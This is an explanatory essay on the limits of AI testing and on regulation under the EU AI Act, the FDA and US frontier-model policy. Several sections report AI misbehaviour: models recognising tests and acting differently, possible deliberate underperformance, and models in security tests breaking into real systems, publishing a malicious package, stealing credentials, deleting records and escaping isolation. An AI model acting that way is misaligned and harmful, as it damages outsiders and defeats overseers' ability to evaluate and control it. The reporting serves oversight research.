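The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing cannot rule out joint failures in very reliable software, since failures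 that occur once in 10 million hours would probably not appear in a century of tests. The same problem arises when one language model checks another, because both may have been trained on much of the same text.

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". An AI developer who claims a one-in-a-billion failure rate must therefore be relying on something other than test results.

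### When 3,000 tests are worth fewer

The rule of three assumes that the test cases resemble real use, that the trials are independent, and that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. AI systems can break all three assumptions.

A test stops resembling real use when users do things that testers did not expect. According to CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from a European think tank, people got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had tested it thoroughly. Even a large test includes few examples of rare situations. If only 150 of the 3,000 conversations involve a user in a mental health crisis, the ceiling on the failure rate for those users is 3/150, or 2%, which is 20 times the overall ceiling. The system can also change after the test. CFG notes that further training can remove a model's safeguards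 for as little as $200, and that connecting a model to new tools can give it dangerous abilities that it lacked during the test.

Tests are not independent when testers reuse their material. If testers write 30 questions and reword each one 100 times, and the chatbot handles every wording of a question in the same way, the 3,000 tests contain only 30 independent trials. The ceiling on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Failures in use can also cluster. A faulty update reaches every user at once, so a system with a good average record can still fail very badly on a single day.

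### Models that recognise tests

Current language models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models do this. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

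The models had AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models, so the problem may grow.

These models were asked directly whether they were being tested, so the results do not show how often a model considers this unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 models with published weights, finds that recognising a test and changing behaviour do not always go together.

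AI models sometimes behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they explicitly reasoned that they were being tested. When researchers suppressed that reasoning, covert actions could increase. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one leading model would behave as its developer intended, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

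If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 3 million clean results from the same kind of test are no better evidence of its behaviour in use than 3,000. Li and colleagues point out that a test can also make a model look worse than it would be in use, because the model may behave badly if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

### Security tests that reached real systems

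Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September 2026 Anthropic published a longer analysis, which added a fourth incident from January.

In the tests, models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in security tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block such attacks in released products.

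Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it identified the accounts as real.

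Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation for the attack but later changed its mind. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted targets. Anthropic has since built such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows how often they would take such actions on a real network, and testing this realistically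 could put outsiders at risk again.

Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented its four incidents. But isolation can fail. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Testers therefore need their own safety plan, including someone who watches the run and can stop it. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

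### Ways to get better evidence

Running a system silently, or in shadow mode, as the Tufts hospitals did with the sepsis model, ensures that the test cases resemble those it will meet in use. Real inputs also give a model fewer signs that it is in a test. A shadow trial can support a claim about accuracy for the people and period it covered, but it cannot show whether doctors would act on an alert. Shadow mode is also less suitable when a system's output affects what happens next. A chatbot can draft a first reply in shadow mode, but the user's next message would have depended on that reply. Similarly, when a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car, engineers can estimate what the car would have done, but they have to guess how everyone else on the road would have reacted.

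A staged release gives the system to a few people first and can show how they respond to it. If the developer of the chatbot offers it to 1% of users, it will handle 10,000 conversations a day, and the ceiling from the 3,000 tests allows up to 10 dangerous answers daily instead of 1,000. A month without a failure would lower the ceiling to about 1 in 100,000, if someone checks for failures and the early users resemble the later ones. Kalra and Paddock recommended such pilot studies for cars, together with rules that regulators revise as results come in. A staged release supports claims about failures that are common enough to appear early and mild enough to tolerate, but it is the wrong method for harms that take years to develop or would be catastrophic the first time.

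Formal proof can cover every input, including those no tester would think of, if engineers can state the required property exactly. They might prove that a recruitment program never sends a rejection without recording the model version. They might also use randomised smoothing to prove that small changes to an image will not change its label. They cannot prove that a chatbot never gives dangerous medical advice, because nobody can define dangerous advice precisely enough. A proof also depends on its assumptions, so it offers no protection if the specification omits a hazard or the hardware breaks.

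Independent replication is evidence that a result does not depend on the developer's choices. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes so that others can repeat its calculations. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, classified crashes by its own standard and counted 64 serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. Such a study can correct a biased comparison, but it cannot show that the result holds in snow or for the next version of the software.

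Outside investigators can also look for failures that a developer has missed. Anthropic has given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to records and staff for an investigation of the four incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed the January incident, which was found only after Anthropic began gathering records to share with METR.

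## Market approval in Europe and for medical devices

For most AI medical devices in the United States, a government agency decides whether the evidence is good enough for the device to go on sale. The provider of a CV-sifting system in the EU will make that decision itself, and an authority may never look at its reasoning unless something goes wrong.

### A hiring system on its way to market

Suppose a company finishes a CV-sifting system in early 2028, after the AI Act's duties for such systems have started. It first works out the system's risk category, which for CV sifting is high-risk under Annex III, the part of the Act that covers stand-alone systems. A tool that only does a narrow task, such as converting CVs to a common format, can be exempt, but a system that profiles applicants to score them can't be. A provider that claims the exemption must record its reasons before release and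 still register the system.

The company then builds the risk file that Article 9 requires, runs its tests and writes the technical documentation. Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist of 94 items for hiring systems, with 488 questions to help developers gather evidence. One item, on the design of the test data, has ten questions, including which languages the system supports and how the provider chose the people who labelled the examples. The provider has to satisfy every item, so good test results cannot make up for missing logs. Punzi and colleagues demonstrate the checklist only on a simplified example and leave a full evaluation for later.

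If the company builds on another firm's language model, it may be unable to answer some of the questions. The model's maker must give regulators a detailed account of how it trained the model and why it made its main design choices, but companies that build on the model are entitled to only part of this information. A voluntary EU code of practice provides a standard form for sharing that part but, according to Punzi and colleagues, adds little information. The regulator may therefore know more about the model than the company that has to vouch for the hiring system.

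Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and changing the product, managing data and reporting incidents. According to Mishcon de Reya's page *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the company then assesses conformity by checking that its quality system meets Article 17, comparing its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and verifying that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation.

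If the provider is satisfied that the system complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (in digital form for software) and enters the system in an EU database. The CE mark on a hiring system therefore means that the provider has declared it compliant, not that anyone else has checked it.

### When an outsider has to check

For some systems, the provider needs a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Article 43 determines which:

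| System | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems for which standards are missing or only partly followed | A notified body |
| Products that other EU laws already cover, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

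According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

A notified body examines the quality system and the technical documentation, as a provider does when it assesses itself. It can also demand access to the training data, ask for more tests or run its own. After approval, it continues to monitor the quality system, as the European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes. Its certificate for a stand-alone system lasts at most four years.

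Hiring systems are exempt from this scrutiny because, according to the Act's recitals, professional certifiers have experience with product safety but not with the different risks of stand-alone AI. Legislators therefore limited the certifiers' role "at least in an initial phase". That is a fair reason not to require thousands of certificates from bodies with no experience of issuing them. However, it leaves the provider to set its own accuracy threshold, judge the remaining risk and decide whether its own system passes. Outside assessment is no guarantee either, as New York's hiring audits showed, but a notified body can refuse a certificate.

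### Standards that came late

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that turns a legal requirement into detailed instructions. The European Commission requests it from a standards organisation, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow a cited standard have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume they meet the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but providers who use another method must show that it meets the law.

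The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated by its research service in October 2026, the two organisations responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed their first deadline of April 2025 and then a second in August. In October 2025 they adopted an exceptional measure that allowed a draft to skip the final vote if national members supported it at the consultation stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that comments from that consultation could be addressed only in the standard's next version. A first edition might therefore contain faults that experts had already pointed out.

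EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only harmonised standard for the AI Act so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* page. The other standards were still in development in October. The draft on cybersecurity, for example, went out for consultation in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page gives January 2027 as its planned publication date.

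EN 18286 helps the hiring company with Article 17 and little else. Following it can show that the company has sound procedures for testing for bias, but not that the CV sifter is unbiased. Until the other standards are published, the company has to decide for itself what counts as adequate data or an appropriate level of robustness.

The legitimacy of the standards is also in question, because private bodies are filling in what the legislators left open. In 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained that the standard-setting process was not transparent or inclusive enough. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found no maladministration by the Commission but still asked it to make the standards bodies' work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

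### The Digital Omnibus

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a law postponing them came into force six days before that date. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as CV-screening tools, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

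According to the recitals, delays in preparing the standards, setting up the national authorities and arranging conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected, and keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. To reduce duplication, the law also takes machinery out of the Act's main regime, on condition that the Commission writes equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. It lets some notified bodies that already assess other products assess the AI in those products too, provided they apply for designation under the Act within 18 months.

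Critics object that people applying for jobs, loans or asylum will go without the Act's protections for another 16 months because institutions missed their own deadlines. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but worried about the delay's effect on fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were still urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

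The delay also widens a gap that was in the Act from the start. The rules cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls such a change a "substantial modification", a term that a recital in the original Act treats as equivalent in substance to a significant design change. The Omnibus clarifies that the exemption applies to a type and model rather than to each copy. A company that sells one copy of its CV sifter on 1 December 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies to new customers for years, while a competitor that launches two days later must comply. Among the exempt systems, only those intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

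The official reasons justify some delay, because without standards assessors would have had little to assess against and most providers would have ended up writing their own test. But they do not explain why systems released during the delay should stay exempt afterwards. Legislators could have postponed the duties and still required every system to meet them within, say, two years of the new date. The exemption may be shorter than it looks, because software needs updating and makers of language models retire old versions. However, it gives companies a reason not to change a working system, even when a redesign would make it fairer.

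### Sandboxes and real-world trials

The Act gives providers two ways to try out a system before completing the conformity assessment. One is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. Companies that follow the plan in good faith are not fined for breaking the Act's rules during the programme, but they must still pay for any damage they cause. They receive a report afterwards that they can use as evidence in the assessment. Every member state must have a sandbox running, alone or with others, by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. The Commission's AI Office may run one for the whole EU, with priority for smaller companies.

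Sandboxes could help with the shortage of standards, since a company can ask the authority what it would accept. But after months of advising a company, officials may find it hard to conclude that its product should not be sold.

The second way is a trial in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority. In some countries, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The trial normally lasts up to six months and can be extended once by the same length. Participants must give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. For the CV sifter, a recruiter might read every application in full and use the system's ranking only for comparison.

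The Omnibus extended these trials from stand-alone systems to products such as medical devices. It also lets member states allow them for cars, aircraft and other products that the Act mostly leaves to separate laws. For this second group, it keeps the rule on consent but drops the condition that outputs must be reversible. A car's failure to brake can't be undone, so the agreed test plan becomes much more important. Such a plan would also have been important in Tempe, where Arizona did not ask Uber for one.

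### Review of AI medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed AI medical devices since the 1990s. Its public list held 1,247 of them in July 2025 and has grown since. About three-quarters are for radiology, and nearly all reached the market by the first of these routes:

| Route | For which devices | Clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already on sale | Often none from patients in a new study |
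| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Usually a clinical study |
| Premarket approval | Those with the highest risk | Normally clinical trials |

A maker that seeks 510(k) clearance has to show "substantial equivalence" to an older device (the predicate). The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The maker of software that marks suspected fractures on X-rays might run it on a few hundred stored images and compare its accuracy with the predicate's. The maker does not usually have to show that patients do better when doctors use the software.

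Predicates can form long chains in which small differences add up, because each device needs to resemble only the one before it. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced these chains in a 2023 article in *The Lancet Digital Health* and found that more than a third of the AI devices they studied descended from a device without AI.

The De Novo route is for devices with no suitable predicate. In 2018 the FDA used it for IDx-DR, the first device it authorised to screen for an eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The maker tested the device on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, the setting it was meant for. It correctly identified 87% of patients with more than mild diabetic eye disease and 90% of those without. Such a trial gives far better evidence than a test on stored images from one hospital, because it includes the staff who take the photographs and the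 patients they see.

Few devices have such evidence. Windecker, Baj and colleagues examined the public summaries of 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025). Only 505 reported a study of clinical performance. Of those studies, 12 were randomised and 41 were prospective, meaning that researchers enrolled patients and then followed what happened. The summaries may leave out studies that the FDA saw, but a hospital choosing a product has to rely on what is public.

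Some medical AI reaches hospitals without FDA review, as Epic's first sepsis model did. US law exempts certain software that supports a doctor's decision, and it has long been unclear which software qualifies.

### Which devices makers recall

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked for signs that thin evidence matters. They searched FDA records for recalls of the 950 AI devices the agency had authorised by November 2024. A recall here means any correction or removal of a product that breaks FDA rules, and for software it may be just an update.

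There were 182 recalls involving 60 devices, about 6% of those studied. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43% of these recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no published clinical validation, and devices without it tended to have more recalls.

The early recalls are worrying because a realistic trial might have caught faults that appear in the first months of use. But the 43% partly reflects how recent many of the devices are. If the FDA authorised a device in January 2024, the researchers could observe it for only ten months, so any recall they found had to be early. Following every device for five years would probably give a lower share.

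The study also cannot show that missing validation causes recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, or the products may be used in so many hospitals that someone is more likely to notice a fault. Some recalls concern the hardware around the software, and clinical validation of the AI would not have prevented those. Makers did not choose at random which devices to validate, so careful companies may both run more trials and write better software.

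To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare recalls per patient among similar products, which requires knowing how many patients each device had served. Even then, a recall shows only that someone found a fault, and it took outside researchers to find the fault in Epic's first sepsis model.

### When an approved system changes

A check applies to the version the assessor saw, but in the EU, changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment do not require a new one. The FDA has a similar arrangement, which Congress authorised in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as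 the device keeps its intended use.

In Ferrario's emergency department example, the provider might have specified in such a plan that it would retrain the model on recent patients, release an update only if the updated model detected urgent cases as well as before in every age group, and otherwise return to the previous version. The nightly updates would then have been routine, but changes by the hospital's own engineers would still have fallen outside the plan.

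The two systems differ mainly in who approves the plan. The FDA's reviewers can reject a plan that is too vague. A European provider that assesses itself also approves its own list of future changes, so it has a reason to write a broad one. An authority could challenge the list later, but only if it reviewed the list.

Ferrario proposes a test for whether an updated system is still the same one. The system must keep the same function, the same requirements for working properly, and the same level of performance against them. Taken literally, the test would count a system as different if its accuracy improved, just as it would if its accuracy declined. The test therefore works only if the provider states in advance how much each measure may change. Stating these limits is good practice anyway, because disputes about whether the system is still the same can then be settled by measurement.

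Authorities also need to know whether two systems on sale at the same time count as the same system, but the Act has no test for this. In one of Ferrario's cases, a vendor offers two face recognition systems for airports. Both use the same open-source models and passed the same tests, but one is faster and costs more. The buyers call them the same product and the vendor disagrees. This dispute is only about money, but if one system turned out to misidentify people, an authority would have to decide whether to withdraw the other as well. The question matters more now that the Omnibus has tied its exemption for older systems to the "type and model", because a company can avoid the Act's requirements by arguing that its new product is the same as an older one.

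A European provider's technical documentation must include a plan for monitoring the system after release. The Commission was due to issue a binding template for this plan by February 2026, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. In the United States, device makers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their product may have caused. Makers usually start recalls themselves, and the FDA classifies each recall by the danger to patients.

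These reporting duties work best for events that people notice, such as an infusion pump delivering too much of a drug. An AI system can also get worse gradually as the mix of patients or job applicants changes, and no single missed diagnosis or rejected CV looks like an incident. Finding this kind of decline requires continually comparing the system's outputs with what later happened, but nobody knows how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

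### The Boeing 737 MAX

Approval can fail even in an industry with strict rules, experienced regulators and decades of data. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS, which contained no AI, repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

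Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It acted only if two different kinds of sensor agreed, and it could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. The safety analysis Boeing gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described this version. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the second kind of sensor and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could also repeat the movement. MCAS could now overpower the pilots, but Boeing did not submit a new analysis of it.

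Boeing also did much of the checking. US law lets the FAA delegate approvals to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays them. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, and later 79 of 91. FAA test pilots knew that MCAS had changed, but the agency's key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

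A congressional investigation reported in September 2020 that Boeing had its own warning signs. The company assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

The crashes had causes beyond delegation, which the FAA had used for decades while flying became extremely safe. No agency could employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. Delegation failed here because Boeing was rushing to match a competitor and wanted to avoid costly new training, and because the people who needed to reconsider the risk did not know what had changed. A provider of a high-risk AI system under pressure to release an update is in a similar position. It decides whether the change is substantial, and deciding that it is means more work and a later launch.

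Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft for well over a year. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high, and cannot overpower the pilots. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them.

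## Testing frontier models before release

Frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, are poorly suited to comparison with drugs. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, made that comparison in spring 2026 when he suggested that the US government vet new AI models "just like an FDA drug".

The FDA could judge IDx-DR because the device only had to detect one eye disease in people with diabetes. A frontier model may write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chest pain, and no trial can cover every use customers will think of. Its developer also doesn't know in advance what it will be able to do, so engineers test its abilities after training it and may miss some. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that a drug has a known formula, whereas a model's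 behaviour depends on further training, what users type and the systems it connects to.

Developers' own staff also use these models before release to write code and do research, often with access to the company's systems. This is like a drug company's employees taking each new medicine for months before the company applies for approval.

Just Security argues that cybersecurity is the area where a firm threshold could work, because whether a software vulnerability exists and whether the model exploits it are both yes-or-no questions. It is much harder to establish whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, since nobody can run the decisive experiment.

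### Four moments for a check

| Moment | What a check can prevent | What the assessor has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A company building a model that it cannot secure or control | Plans, security arrangements and results from earlier models |
| Before internal use | Damage by the model inside the company, or to outsiders from there | Early tests of the new model |
| Before release | Misuse by customers, and harm from faults that tests can find | Full tests of the model and its safeguards |
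| Before publishing weights | Permanent loss of control over copies | The same tests, repeated after someone has tried to remove the safeguards |

The evidence is better at release than before training, but by then some of the danger already exists, because a dangerous model can be stolen even if its developer decides not to release it. CFG mentions Meta's LLaMA model, which spread further than Meta intended. CFG wants governments to define which systems nobody should build, and to demand safety guarantees before development starts. This raises Collingridge's problem, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. An assessor can still check whether the company could prevent theft without predicting what the model will do.

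A check before internal use would determine what the model is allowed to do, for example whether it can change the company's code without a person's approval. The testing incidents of 2026 made such checks more urgent. LawAI, a legal research organisation, responded to the incidents by calling for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into how companies use models internally.

### From access to decision

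An evaluation begins when the developer gives testers access to the model, ideally in two versions. One has the same safeguards customers will get, and the other rarely refuses requests. Testers who have only the safeguarded version may learn that the model refuses to attack a network, but not whether it is capable of doing so.

Capability tests measure what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Testers give it a hard task and the tools a competent attacker would have. One test used by the UK AI Security Institute is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Low scores may understate the model's capability, because a better-equipped attacker might succeed where the testers failed, and a model that recognises the test may deliberately underperform.

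Tests of safeguards measure how hard it is for users to access a model's dangerous abilities. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. The chance that it blocks 500 independent attempts in a row is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so a persistent user will almost certainly get through unless someone notices and closes the account. A high block rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developer also watches for people who keep trying.

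Outside testers then repeat some of this work or look for what the company's staff missed. The developer compares all the results with its safety framework, which commits it in advance to certain measures at certain levels of danger. One threshold might be that the model gives real help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. If the model crosses that threshold, the framework might require the company to protect the weights better and add stronger filters before release.

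However, the company writes the framework, can amend it, and decides whether the model has crossed a loosely worded threshold. Its executives also make the final decision. The company usually publishes the main results in a report, often called a system card, but it chooses which tests to describe.

### Who tests, and with what power

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for government testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI assesses what the models can do and what that means for national security, but it cannot stop a release under these agreements. The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation and cannot block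 a model's release.

Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. These organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

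Comparing METR to a bank examiner slightly overstates its power. An examiner works for an authority that can restrict the bank, while METR influences companies mainly by publishing its findings. A report published after a model's launch is too late to influence public opinion on whether the company should release it.

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

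Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start a month before the standards exist, and the companies have set no date for the audits to finish.

### Mythos, Fable and the government

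In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool.

Some people dismissed this as publicity. Ball and Frazier (2026) reply in *Kicking the Tires* that outside tests supported Anthropic, since the UK institute found that Mythos could complete the institute's 32-step attack with some reliability. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, but a less certain improvement in its ability to find them.

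The White House scheduled a ceremony for 21 May to sign an order on testing frontier models, but called it off about three hours beforehand. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser, had phoned the president, reportedly to pass on fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing.

On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency now decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and under section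 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

That same day Anthropic gave another 150 organisations access to Mythos (Fortune, 2026). On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of a newer model, Mythos 5. Fable's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had controlled the risk in April by restricting access to the model, but with Fable it relied on safeguards to limit what users could get from it, so testing those safeguards became most important.

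On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred non-US citizens from using Fable and Mythos, and the public lost all access. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours limited government, objected that the controls were justified by verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation. The department let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June, and both models returned on 1 July.

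The government could undo this release because the models ran on Anthropic's computers. If Anthropic had published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept working despite the same order.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Its main evidence, besides Fable, is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to launch openly on 26 June but limited to a few partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. According to Stratfor, OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access process the "long-term default".

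The think tank is on the political left, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had also called the June order the start of involuntary preapproval. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing who could use new models. A White House official responded that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

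The official was right that no law required OpenAI to wait. But the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. "Licensing" is a fair description of what happened that summer, although ordinary licensing comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and refused to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

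### State, European and Chinese rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, rely on disclosure. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the duties they share. A large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, the security of model weights and the developer's decisions about internal use. The developer must also publish a report on each new model before or at the time of deployment, so state officials may first see the test results on launch day.

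| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required |

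*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach as a way to produce evidence for later rules. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives the government ways to check their claims. The report accepts that these checks are still underdeveloped and that California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

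European rules cover more models and more kinds of risk. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, which matters because an efficiently trained model can be dangerous too. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. CSIS notes that the European rules, unlike the state laws, cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

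Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to give the AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time it goes on the market. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the company launches the model. If the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the company if it refuses.

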